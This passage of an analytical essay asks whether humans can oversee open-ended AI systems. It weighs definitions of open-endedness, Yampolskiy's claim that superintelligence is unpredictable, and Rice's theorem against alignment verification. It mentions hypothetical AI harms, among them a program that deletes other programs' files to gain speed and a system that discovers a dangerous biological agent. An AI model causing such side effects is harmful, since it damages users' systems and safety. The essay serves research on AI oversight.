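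The essay then introduces a second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. You are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. This seems a decisive case against inferring uncertainty about outcomes from uncertainty about actions.

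*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a general program based on this distinction. It argues for predicting what it calls validity indicators, such as whether a system will succeed or behave safely, rather than the system's full behavior. In one example, a company asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company wants the content to be original, even surprising, but also wants to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive material and persuade people to buy the product.

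In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works without a proof checker or a known goal, using 15 language models and about 16,000 questions. They had a model rate each question on 18 scales of what it demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences, and on how hard the answer is to guess. A simple statistical predictor then used these ratings to estimate whether a given model would answer correctly, without trying to predict the answer itself.

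Zhou and colleagues measured how reliably the predictor gave a higher chance of success to questions the model got right than to questions it got wrong. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The average was 0.84 when the predictor had trained on questions from the same tasks, 0.81 for tasks it had never seen, and 0.75 for entire benchmarks it had never seen. The models are old, and none of the questions came from an open-ended system. Still, the results support both sides of the argument, since people can predict whether an answer will be right without predicting the answer, but their predictions get worse as the questions become less familiar. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training data with better coverage of the possible demands would close most of the gap. That coverage may be hard to achieve for an open-ended system, which might keep producing tasks outside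 the data.

### When the consequences are what is new

A proof's validity is easy to separate from the theorem's content because Lean's rules stay the same while the theorems change. Such a separation fails when the novelty lies in the consequences the overseer cares about. Lean can confirm that a theorem's proof is valid, but not whether the theorem could be used to break a cipher. The marketing speech is a harder case than the theorem because whatever makes it original may also make it offensive.

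Suppose the engineer scores programs by their effects on the people who run them. If the archive is open-ended under that score, there is always a later program whose effects she would predict less well. Switching to a feature that is easier to predict wouldn't help, because she needs to predict the effects on people.

The observer does a little better if she only has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program will cause serious harm. She can always answer "fifty-fifty", which gives her a loss of exactly one bit on the logarithmic score, so her loss need never exceed that. If her probabilities are well judged, a loss that keeps rising can only mean that she is drifting toward having no idea of the answer. Even with this limit on her loss, she could therefore end up unable to tell whether a program will kill someone.

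Knowing a system's goal may not help the observer predict what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers could predict the result of a game because the program had one fixed aim and was good at achieving it. Many open-ended systems have no such aim, and if a system changes its own goals, knowledge of its earlier ones could become useless.

### From novelty to harm

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Sheth and colleagues argue from the definition that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable, which limits people's ability to anticipate harmful outcomes. For common scores, a lower loss on an artifact means that the observer gave it a higher probability. Novelty means that there is always a later artifact with a higher expected loss. They infer that there is always a later artifact to which the observer gives a lower probability on average.

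For any single outcome, a higher loss means that the observer gave that outcome a lower probability. When chance affects what the system produces, however, expected loss and the average probability given to the actual outcome can both rise. Suppose the engineer always gives a probability of 0.5 to whatever program 20 turns out to be. Her expected loss is one bit and her average probability is 0.5. For program 40, she gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.99 in 80 percent of cases and 1/1024, a loss of ten bits, in the other 20 percent. Her expected loss doubles to about two bits, but her average probability rises to about 0.79.

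The two averages diverge because a confident mistake greatly worsens the logarithmic score but barely lowers the average probability. Sheth and colleagues could easily repair the argument by using the geometric mean of the probabilities, for which the inference is valid, or by leaving probability out and referring only to expected loss. The geometric mean multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, and falls here from 0.5 to about 0.25. The example may also help their case. An overseer may well prefer the system that always leaves her unsure to the one that she predicts almost perfectly until it shocks her, because she will be on her guard with the first.

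The step from "less predictable" to "unpredictable" is a bigger problem, because novelty supports only the first. In the shrinking course of lessons, the programs keep getting less predictable forever, yet the engineer still gives each one a better than 93 percent chance. Hughes and colleagues make a similar leap when they write, "somewhat imprecisely" by their own account, that an open-ended system induces Knightian uncertainty in an observer who is learning. Knightian uncertainty means having no quantifiable knowledge of what may happen, but the engineer in the shrinking course can assign a probability to every possible outcome.

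The conclusion about harm depends on a premise that isn't in the definition. Sheth and colleagues define harm separately, as a quantity h that assigns a number to each artifact, and they define risk as the harm the observer expects given what she has seen. The definitions of novelty and learnability don't involve h. In the example of the course of lessons, if every program had zero harm, the archive would be just as surprising and perfectly safe. If all the harm were instead in program 11, which an engineer who has read ten programs predicts better than any later program, her prediction losses would be the same as when every program was harmless.

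Sheth and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap when they discuss misalignment. They write that a failure of alignment can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone, because it also requires a notion of human values. The same applies to harm, but they don't qualify their claim about unpredictability in this way.

They also argue that open-ended AI is harder to predict because it has no fixed objective, whereas people can at least expect an ordinary reinforcement learning system to favor behavior that earns a high reward. Many open-ended systems may lack a fixed objective, but the definition doesn't require this. AlphaGo, which Hughes and colleagues count as open-ended, was trained only to win at Go. Human experts couldn't predict its moves, but they could reasonably expect it to beat them.

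Several parts of the claim hold. If the engineer stops reading and keeps using her old forecast, there will always be programs that it predicts less well, whatever features she scores. This follows from the definition alone, though it may matter very little in practice. Sheth and colleagues are also right that people will struggle to list an open-ended system's failures in advance, at least where those failures depend on the content that keeps changing. Their broader warning is sound for any system that meets two further conditions: the overseer's loss becomes large on the features that determine harm, and the artifacts can do damage before anyone has examined them. Their example of a research system that might discover a dangerous biological agent plausibly meets both. The danger from such a system is real, but the argument for it depends on what the system can make and where its products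 go.

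## Other definitions, and whether they require a surprised observer

The definition by Hughes and colleagues requires an observer that makes predictions. Most other definitions do not, and some have no observer at all, so the apparent conflict with oversight comes partly from the choice of definition. Soros and colleagues list several older definitions, including one from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry that requires only that the number of possible types far exceed the number of individuals in any realistic population. With or without an observer, a machine that prints random strings of 100 letters would meet this requirement, because there are about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ such strings.

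### Surprise despite knowing the rules

In artificial life, surprise was part of a formal test long before 2024. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, wanted to stop researchers from calling every unexpected result "emergent". Taking the Turing test as their model, they proposed a test with three clauses:

- **Design.** A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L1.
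- **Observation.** An observer who is "fully aware of the design" describes what the running system does as a whole, in a language L2.
- **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the programmed interactions and the observed behavior is "non-obvious to the observer", who therefore experiences surprise.

The designer and the observer can be the same person. Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left, and when it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Eventually the ant builds a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction, and people who know both rules are still surprised to see it. A wall-following robot fails the test. Its designer gave it one behavior that seeks walls and another that avoids obstacles,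 and anyone who knows this can readily work out that it will follow walls.

So the engineer could know every rule of the system that fills her archive and still not foresee what it will do. But this kind of surprise can wear off. Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules were a clear case of emergence in 1987. Ronald and colleagues suggest they may no longer count as one, because the technique has become so common in computer graphics.

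The test also requires much less than open-endedness does, because one surprise is enough to pass. Once the ant's highway has begun, it is about as predictable as a program's output can be, so the ant would fail the 2024 definition, which requires a system to keep producing artifacts that are harder to predict. The test is also more about explanation than prediction. Someone who has run the ant ten times from the same grid can forecast the highway without being able to explain why the rules produce it. Ronald and colleagues mention a variant in which the observer writes down her expectations before the run, which is closer to scoring a forecast.

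### New to the observer, but not necessarily unexpected

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, define open-endedness relative to an observer but don't require surprise. Their definition applies to any process that generates "tokens", such as goals, policies or organisms. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which it generates a token that is new from her perspective. The observer can be a person or an algorithm that measures novelty.

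This definition allows the observer to predict each new token. Its own examples include an agent whose goal is to count to N, where N keeps growing. Every goal is new, but an observer who can count could list them all in advance. Under the 2024 definition, counting isn't open-ended for that observer, because her prediction loss is always zero.

A system can also meet the 2024 definition but not this one. Suppose a lamp has a 10 percent chance each night of being switched, whether it is on or off. An observer who knows this and sees the lamp today has an expected loss of about 0.47 bits when predicting its state tomorrow and 0.99 bits when predicting its state in ten days. The loss rises toward one bit as she predicts further ahead, and it falls for any given day as that day approaches. The lamp is therefore novel and learnable in the formal sense, at least if the loss includes pure chance,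 as it did for the random walk. But it has only two states, so it soon stops producing anything new to her. Zhu and Van Roy describe both definitions as based on novelty and learnability. However, the definition by Sigaud and colleagues has no learnability condition, and its "novelty" is something other than uncertainty about the future.

Sigaud and colleagues regard counting as a trivial case. One of their remedies is a more demanding observer, who accepts only tokens that are "interestingly new". Another is a process that keeps generating new spaces of goals as well as new goals. An observer could accept as new only what she failed to expect, but the requirement of surprise would then come from her own standard.

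*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a similar idea of novelty to search for simulations that keep producing unfamiliar images. An AI model trained on images and text turns each image into a list of numbers, which the program uses to compare the image with the most similar earlier one from the same simulation. A simulation scores well if its images differ even from their closest earlier matches. The score involves no forecast, so a simulation can score well even if an observer could predict every image.

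### Novelty that breaks the model

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, judge novelty against a model of the system. The model describes what kinds of thing the system contains and how they can vary. A *meta-model* supplies the concepts for writing such descriptions, much as the key to a map explains its symbols. They distinguish three types of novelty:

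- **Variation** stays within the model, as when a finch's beak gets bigger.
- **Innovation** changes the model, as when a new species enters an ecosystem.
- **Emergence** changes the meta-model, as when single cells first form a multicellular animal and the description needs a new level of organization.

Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence. They exclude variation because every changing system has it, including a car. Other researchers have borrowed these three types without this restriction. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) assigns a kind of open-endedness to each type, and *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) counts the continual production of any of them as open-ended. An archive that endlessly produced minor variants of one sorting program could be open-ended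 under the definitions in these two papers, but not under Banzhaf and colleagues' definition.

Suppose the engineer keeps a catalog of the kinds of program in her archive. The first program that plays chess is an innovation if the catalog has no heading for games, but with a broader catalog it might be only a variation. Banzhaf and colleagues accept this consequence. They note that a new species would not fall outside a model that already described the ecosystem with that species in it.

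If the engineer's catalog covers everything she can imagine, then innovation means that she failed to predict the program. But people often expect things that their working model leaves out. When a company announces a product a year early, economists can foresee the launch but still have to add the product to their model when it happens. *Open-Endedness: Definitions and Shortcuts* (2016), a short companion paper by four of the same researchers, discusses simulations with built-in code to recognize an emergent novelty that the designer anticipated. So on their definition, emergence doesn't have to surprise anyone.

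The companion paper also separates the model that a programmer implements from the model that a scientist uses to describe the running program. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and fixed rules determine its next state from its neighbors. The programmer's model never changes, but an observer soon needs new concepts, such as the "glider", a pattern that travels across the grid. The paper counts this as emergence but suggests that such simulations are unlikely to keep producing it, because code that follows a fixed model can't directly use the new higher-level things.

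Physical limits also constrain open-endedness. If each entity at one level contains ten entities from the level below, a single entity at level six needs a million at the bottom. Banzhaf and colleagues conjecture that no finite, discrete system can be open-ended forever. They call a system "effectively open-ended" if it produces enough open-ended events for the purpose at hand.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, write about living systems and define open-endedness as a system's reconstruction of its own variables, measurements, means of acting and norms "through which future viability is defined". They list "syntactic open-endedness" among several provisional signs that an experimenter could look for. The definition doesn't mention an outside observer's surprise, but an overseer who relied on knowing the system's old norms would have to learn the new ones.

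### Conditions and counts without an observer

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, asked what an evolving world needs in order to keep going. They proposed four conditions:

1. Individuals must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new opportunities to meet that criterion.
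3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The potential size and complexity of individuals must be unbounded in principle.

None of these four conditions involves anyone's expectations. They also do not amount to a definition, because a world could meet all four and still stall. Soros and Stanley tested the conditions in Chromaria, a simulated world in which a creature reproduces by planting itself somewhere with colors similar to its own. They report that it stagnated when one of the conditions was not met. This is good evidence that the condition matters in Chromaria, but weaker evidence that every open-ended world needs all four.

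The third condition may trouble an overseer because it rules out making the individuals' choices for them, which limits how she can steer. It doesn't stop her from predicting. The minimal criterion still gives her some control. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, describe it as one "lever" for controlling the speed and open-endedness of evolution, but admit that researchers knew little about how to use such levers. The engineer could require every program to pass a security test before the system builds on it, without predicting which programs will pass.

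Mark Bedau's evolutionary activity statistics are calculated from a record of what evolved. The analyst chooses which components to track, such as genes or species, and a component's activity score rises for as long as it persists. Some components persist by luck, so the analyst compares the results with a version of the same world in which selection is random. Evolution counts as unbounded if components that do better than luck would explain keep appearing, and diversity or total activity keeps growing. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a more recent procedure by Alastair Channon, which combines five methods of analysis to look for trends in adaptive novelty, accumulated adaptive success, diversity and complexity.

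These statistics don't depend on surprise. A recorded run gives the same numbers even if the viewer has memorized it. The statistics still depend on human judgment, because someone has to decide which components count as different. Banzhaf and colleagues point out that such measures presuppose this decision and that the underlying model is usually left unstated.

### The information needed to earn a reward

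Zhu and Van Roy object that novelty and learningability don't guarantee improvement, which Sigaud and colleagues also name as the main limitation of their own definition. Zhu and Van Roy therefore base their definition on reward, and ask how much an agent has to know about its environment to earn a given reward.

They work with *bandits*, simple learning problems named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses an action, or "arm", and receives a reward that may be partly random. The symbol θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is

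B_ρ = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much knowledge of the facts goes into the choice. Strictly, the definition takes an infimum, a lower limit that actual ways of choosing may approach but never reach.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of eight doors, all equally likely. An agent that guesses earns 1/8 on average and needs no information, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is zero. Winning every time takes three bits, enough to identify one door in eight. Winning half the time takes only about 0.6 bits.

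Zhu and Van Roy then take the bit-equivalent of the agent's expected reward in each round and average it over the first T rounds. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. An agent that does so achieves open-ended learning.

No bandit with a finite number of arms qualifies. The agent can use what it learns only to pick an arm, and picking one of eight arms never takes more than three bits, even if the agent acquires infinite information. For example, if an arm always gives the same unknown reward between 0 and 1, the agent learns that reward to infinitely many decimal places from a single pull, but nearly all those digits are useless for choosing an arm.

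An infinite number of arms isn't enough either. The agent can try at most T arms in T rounds. If the arms' average payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, the average bit-equivalent can't exceed the logarithm of T, which increases by only one bit when T doubles.

Their positive example is the "insatiable linear bandit", which can be pictured as an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The values follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on. In each round the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus noise. If it knew the values of the first m switches, it could turn on just the ones with positive values and earn about m/12 on average. There are always more switches to learn about, and learning about them keeps raising the agent's reward.

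Thompson sampling, a standard method, fails here. It draws a plausible value for every unknown and acts as if those values were true. With endless unexplored switches, the draw always makes more of them look good, and each one the agent turns on reduces its reward by 1 on average. If the agent considers only a fixed number of switches, it eventually runs out of useful things to learn. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent succeeds if it considers a limited number of switches at a time and raises the limit on a suitable schedule. A variant whose rewards are only 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so rewards don't have to grow without bound.

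This definition has no outside observer, but it does have a point of view. Zhu and Van Roy treat θ as random to represent what the agent's designer doesn't know beforehand, and that has a consequence for oversight. Write H(A) for the designer's uncertainty, in bits, about which action the agent will take in some future round. In the switch example,

H(A) ≥ I(θ; A) ≥ the bit-equivalent of the expected reward in that round

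If the agent achieves open-ended learning, the last quantity grows on average in proportion to time, so H(A) must too. A designer who tries to forecast the agent's exact actions from the start will therefore do worse and worse without limit. The novelty condition alone doesn't guarantee this much unpredictability, as the shrinking course of lessons showed.

The result applies only when someone who knows no more than the designer did at the start tries to predict the agent's exact actions. An overseer who set the switches herself already knows θ. If she doesn't know θ but sees everything the agent sees, she may be able to work out its next action by running its algorithm, unless the agent chooses partly at random. Even the designer can predict that an agent will earn about 100 per round once it has mastered 1,200 switches, much as Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win.

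The definition is hard to apply to the archive because it so far covers only bandits. Zhu and Van Roy leave environments with changing states to future work, and in the archive each program changes what the system can build next. The definition also needs a reward, which many open-ended systems don't have.

### Can anyone measure open-endedness?

The artificial life researchers Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue against trying to quantify open-endedness, because an open-ended system will eventually move outside the current model of its behavior, and so outside any measure based on that model. They propose studying the mechanisms that produce open-endedness instead.

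They illustrate the argument with eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which parasites evolve. They began with measures that suit any evolving system, but had to add new ones to analyze particular innovations in the arms race against the parasites. Channon and colleagues conclude that researchers need both kinds of measure. Stepney and Hickinbotham were less skeptical in an earlier paper with Clark and other colleagues, where they proposed a definition and a measure of their own.

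Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros object for a different reason, that identifying open-endedness involves a subjective judgment about what is interesting. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* accepts this subjectivity and uses the AI model that represents the images in place of a human viewer. Researchers can then calculate a score, but its quality depends on how well the model substitutes for that viewer.

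Hughes and colleagues reply to Stepney and Hickinbotham that quantifying open-endedness is "both possible and important". Their definition deals well with part of the objection. When a system does something the observer's model didn't allow for, she predicts badly and her loss goes up, so the measure registers the change.

But she has to choose the features to score beforehand, so the objection still applies to anything she leaves out. Scoring the raw text of every program would leave nothing out, but a high loss might mean only that the system has started using odd variable names. So the skeptics seem right that no fixed measure will capture everything that matters forever. Measuring can still be useful, since one set of features might work for years before she has to revise it.

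Sigaud and colleagues note that nobody can confirm in a finite time that a process will produce new tokens forever. They suggest counting an agent's new goals over its life and extrapolating. The agent counts as open-ended if the total keeps growing, even logarithmically, rather than levelling off. The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Growth may stop after the data ends, or the total may level off because the system has moved on to a kind of novelty that the count doesn't include. The second error is probably worse for an overseer, because she might watch the system less closely just when it has started doing something she isn't tracking.

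The table compares the definitions, with "overseer" meaning someone in the engineer's position.

| Definition | Whose viewpoint | Does it entail that the overseer is surprised? |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues: novel and learnable | Whoever predicts the artifacts | Yes, if she is that observer, but the surprise may be tiny |
| Ronald and colleagues: design, observation, surprise | Someone who fully knows the design | Yes, if she is that observer, but once is enough and it can wear off |
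| Sigaud and colleagues: new tokens keep arriving | A person or algorithm that judges what is new | No; she can predict every step of a count |
| Banzhaf and colleagues: continual innovation or emergence | Whoever chooses the model and meta-model | Only if the model covers everything she can imagine |
| López-Díaz and Gershenson: the system rebuilds its own variables and norms | None; the terms are the system's own | No |
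| Soros and Stanley: four necessary conditions | None | No, but the third condition limits steering |
| Evolutionary activity statistics | None, once an analyst has chosen the components | No; a replay gives the same numbers |
| Zhu and Van Roy: growing bit-equivalent | The agent's designer, before learning starts | Yes for exact actions forecast from the start, if she knows only what the designer knew; not for rewards |

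## General arguments that discoveries cannot be foreseen

Defining open-endedness without an observer doesn't make a system's outputs any easier to foresee. Several older arguments, which don't mention open-endedness, imply that nobody can predict a discovery, the actions of a cleverer agent, or what an arbitrary program will do. If they are right, the engineer will have trouble predicting what her archive will contain, whichever definition she uses.

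### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper wanted to refute "historicism", his name for theories such as Marxism that claim to predict the course of history. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. He thought the second premise convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

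If an engineer predicts tomorrow's program line by line, she already has the program today, so she has made the discovery herself instead of foreseeing it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people don't have yet, then nobody has it now, but it doesn't follow that any is coming. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The objection seems logically right, but it matters less for the archive, where we already assume that new things will keep arriving.

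Popper admitted that his short argument wasn't a proof. He published one in 1982, which aims to show that no scientist or calculating machine "can possibly predict, by scientific methods, its own future results". One obstacle is time, because a machine that forecasts its own state an hour from now has to work out everything it will do in that hour, including the forecasting, and will generally not finish before the hour is up.

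But the engineer is trying to predict a system other than herself. A faster computer could run a copy of the archive's system and reach program 30 first, provided it had the same inputs and random numbers. Popper could correctly reply that the copy made the discovery early and that nobody foresaw it, but this may not matter to an overseer who only wants to see the program before it can affect anything. Popper's conclusion has more force when applied to a whole society, because the society's fastest computers are part of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

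### What Popper leaves open

Popper objected to forecasts of history only to the extent that new knowledge would affect the events. He also distinguished conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies, and regarded the conditional kind as typical of science. An engineer makes a conditional prediction when she says that a program will send no email if it runs on a machine without a network connection.

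People can also foresee the general kind of discovery that will be made. The Mises Wire essay mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set.

People can also forecast the timing of a discovery without knowing its content. The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, though he argued in the same essay that what came afterwards was largely unknowable. He didn't need a design for the machine to propose these dates, which may turn out to be wrong.

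Sometimes the limits of a discovery can be known in advance. For example, any program that sorts ten different items by comparing two at a time will need at least 22 comparisons for some starting orders, because the items can start in 3,628,800 orders and 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2,097,152 possibilities. The engineer therefore knows that no such program in her archive will ever beat this limit.

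Some of these forecasts are more secure than others. Popper distinguished laws from trends, which can stop or reverse when conditions change. If the archive has produced a faster sorting program every month for two years, the engineer who forecasts another is relying on a trend. A forecast based on the limit on comparisons is more secure, because that limit is a theorem and no later discovery will overturn it.

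### Deutsch's stronger version

The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, develops a similar distinction in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). According to a review in Times Higher Education, he distinguishes prediction, which rests on present knowledge, from prophecy, which fails because nobody can imagine future knowledge. Hughes and colleagues draw on the book's account of how knowledge grows. In their version, an open-ended system must eventually create, refute and refine its own explanations by testing them against a source of evidence. They don't derive their novelty condition from Deutsch's claim about prophecy.

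Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Popper. In a sentence quoted on the website noah's notes, he writes that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome", when new knowledge will significantly affect events. The website adds that people in 1900 hadn't conceived of the internet at all, so they didn't think it unlikely.

If even probabilities are unavailable, it is unclear what the observer in the 2024 definition is doing when she makes predictions. She could, in principle, assign a probability to every possible program text without imagining what any of the programs would do. But those probabilities would tell her little about the programs' effects, which are probably what Deutsch has in mind.

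Still, Deutsch seems to rule out too much. In the theorem-inventing loop built by Kasaura and colleagues, one target theorem appeared in five of 20 runs, so someone could reasonably put its chance of appearing in another run from the same starting point at about one in four. Deutsch might reply that a frequency is not an explanation, and that mathematicians already knew this theorem. Both points are fair, but an overseer can use a frequency she can't explain as long as the conditions stay the same. His claim is more convincing about what an archive will contain in 50 years, because nobody has similar cases to count.

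### Predicting a better player

Vinge had met the problem of foresight as a writer, when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the start of the editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay, Vinge described writers who tried to extrapolate technology and felt "an opaque wall across the future".

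The reasoning resembles Popper's, but it concerns skill instead of knowledge. Predicting all the moves of a stronger player, such as Deep Blue, would require that player's skill, but expecting it to win would not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) applies this to human players. In any position, a weak player would guess the same move for Garry Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, so believing that Kasparov is stronger changes only the weak player's prediction of the game's result.

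A belief in a player's skill also changes what you should conclude from a surprise. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you should lower your estimate of your chances, because the move is probably better than you realize. If its random imitator, RandomBlue, makes the same move, you should raise your estimate, because the move is probably a mistake. Similarly, when a system is good at pursuing a goal, an unexpected program from it is more likely to be a clever step toward that goal than a mistake, which should reassure the engineer only if she shares the goal.

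Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives another reason why unpredictable moves need not have unpredictable effects. A novice facing a powerful chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the board, because it has no arm. The novice doesn't need to understand the program's strategy to know this.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, generalizes the chess argument. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. *On Controllability of AI*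 (2020) repeats the proof.

At most, this shows that a person can't predict *every* decision. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict a superintelligent player's move when only one move is legal. *Vingean uncertainty* acknowledges a broader exception for domains, such as tic-tac-toe, that are so simple and closed that people already know the best play.

The proof also doesn't account for tools. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* is more careful, and says that whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". A person who runs a copy of the program may predict every move and still be a poor player. Yampolskiy defines a superintelligence as smarter than any person, but not as smarter than a person with a copy of it, so predicting it with a copy doesn't contradict the definition. In practice, the copy may be too expensive, or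 the system may respond to events that the copy can't reproduce, but the proof doesn't rely on either of these obstacles.

Yampolskiy also suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the intelligence gap between the predictor and the system. RandomBlue is a counterexample because it plays far worse than Deep Blue but its moves are just as hard to predict. Yampolskiy himself quotes an Arbital passage on how an AI less competent than a human might be unpredictable because it searches among options that people handle badly. Many open-ended systems may be closer to this kind of AI than to a superintelligence.

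Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This would follow only if safety required predicting every action. He grants that people can often predict a system's overall behavior without knowing the steps, and that his result doesn't rule out statistical prediction that beats chance.

His best point is that the steps can do harm even when the outcome is as expected. He writes that there are many ways to reach any desirable result, and that the great majority are undesirable and unsafe. The engineer might expect a faster sorting program and get one that gains its speed by deleting other programs' files to free memory. Predicting the faster sorting wouldn't have warned her about the deletions. She would have needed to know something about the program's side effects, though much less than its every step.

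### Why no test works for every program

The argument from computation rests on theorems that people often state too broadly. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. "Sorts every list correctly" is one such property. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

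The standard proof, set out in an appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), relies on Alan Turing's earlier result about halting. Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Now suppose that someone had a perfect test for sorting programs. Take any program X and input w, and write a new program that does two things when it receives a list:

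1. It runs X on w and waits for X to stop.
2. It then sorts the list by a method known to work.

The new program sorts every list if X stops on w, and sorts nothing if X never stops. So the perfect test for sorting would also determine whether X stops on w, for any X and w, and Turing proved that no program can do this. The same construction works for any other property that the theorem covers.

The undecidable question is about *all* programs at once, so the theorem doesn't imply that any particular program is impossible to check. Yampolskiy quotes Rahwan and Cebrian as saying that there are fundamental limits to verifying that "a particular piece of code" will always behave as desired unless we execute it. This gets the theorem backwards, since a proof can establish that a particular sorting program always works without anyone running it, while no number of test runs can.

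*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI and concludes that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model's outputs, given its inputs, satisfy a nontrivial standard of alignment. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes a related use of the theorem. It finds that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, so deciding whether a machine is intelligent, contained or moral isn't necessarily impossible. The theorem also doesn't cover every question about a program. Whether a program finishes within a million steps on a given input is decidable, because an overseer can run it for a million steps and see whether it finishes.

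### Programs built to be checked

Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model. The usual way around undecidability is likewise to restrict which programs are accepted. An engineer who needs a sorting program, for example, can require a language in which every loop has a limit fixed before it starts, so that every program stops. Or she can require each program to come with a proof that it sorts correctly, and reject any program whose proof fails.

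An overseer who accepts only programs proven to be good will reject some good ones, because their proofs are missing or too hard to find. Rice's theorem rules out a test that is right about every program, but not a cautious one that sometimes answers "don't know". Rejecting a few good programs is usually acceptable if the test never passes a bad one.

Melo and colleagues also propose that a system should always halt. An engineer can then learn what the program does with any one input by running it and waiting, but this doesn't make every property decidable. For example, suppose a program receives a number n, runs X on w for n steps, and sounds an alarm if X has stopped by then. It halts for every n, but a procedure that could tell, for every such program, whether *some* n would set off the alarm would again solve the halting problem.

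A limit on the inputs removes this difficulty. A program that only arranges ten numbered cards has 3,628,800 possible starting orders, and if it always halts, a computer can try them all. The halting problem is also decidable in principle for a real computer running on its own, because it has only finitely many states. But even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an engineer is far more likely to be limited by time than by Turing's theorem.

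Some processes also seem to have no shortcut, so the only way to learn their exact state after a million steps is to carry out every step. Their large-scale behavior may still be predictable. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who took simple grid-based programs of this kind and found simpler programs that reproduced their large-scale behavior without the details.

### Undecidability and open-ended evolution

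Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, argue that a demanding kind of open-endedness requires undecidability. They study systems that follow a fixed, computable rule from a known starting state. Such a system is open-ended in their basic sense if, at any time, it will later reach a more complex state. If complexity meant the length of the shortest program that produces a state, a program that lists every string in order would qualify.

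They therefore define *strong* open-ended evolution, in which complexity also never drops by much, and measure complexity in ways that give low scores to random strings. They call a system adapted at a step if a short program can compute its environment from its current state. They prove that if a system keeps returning to adapted states, and those states show strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can list infinitely many of the steps at which it is adapted.

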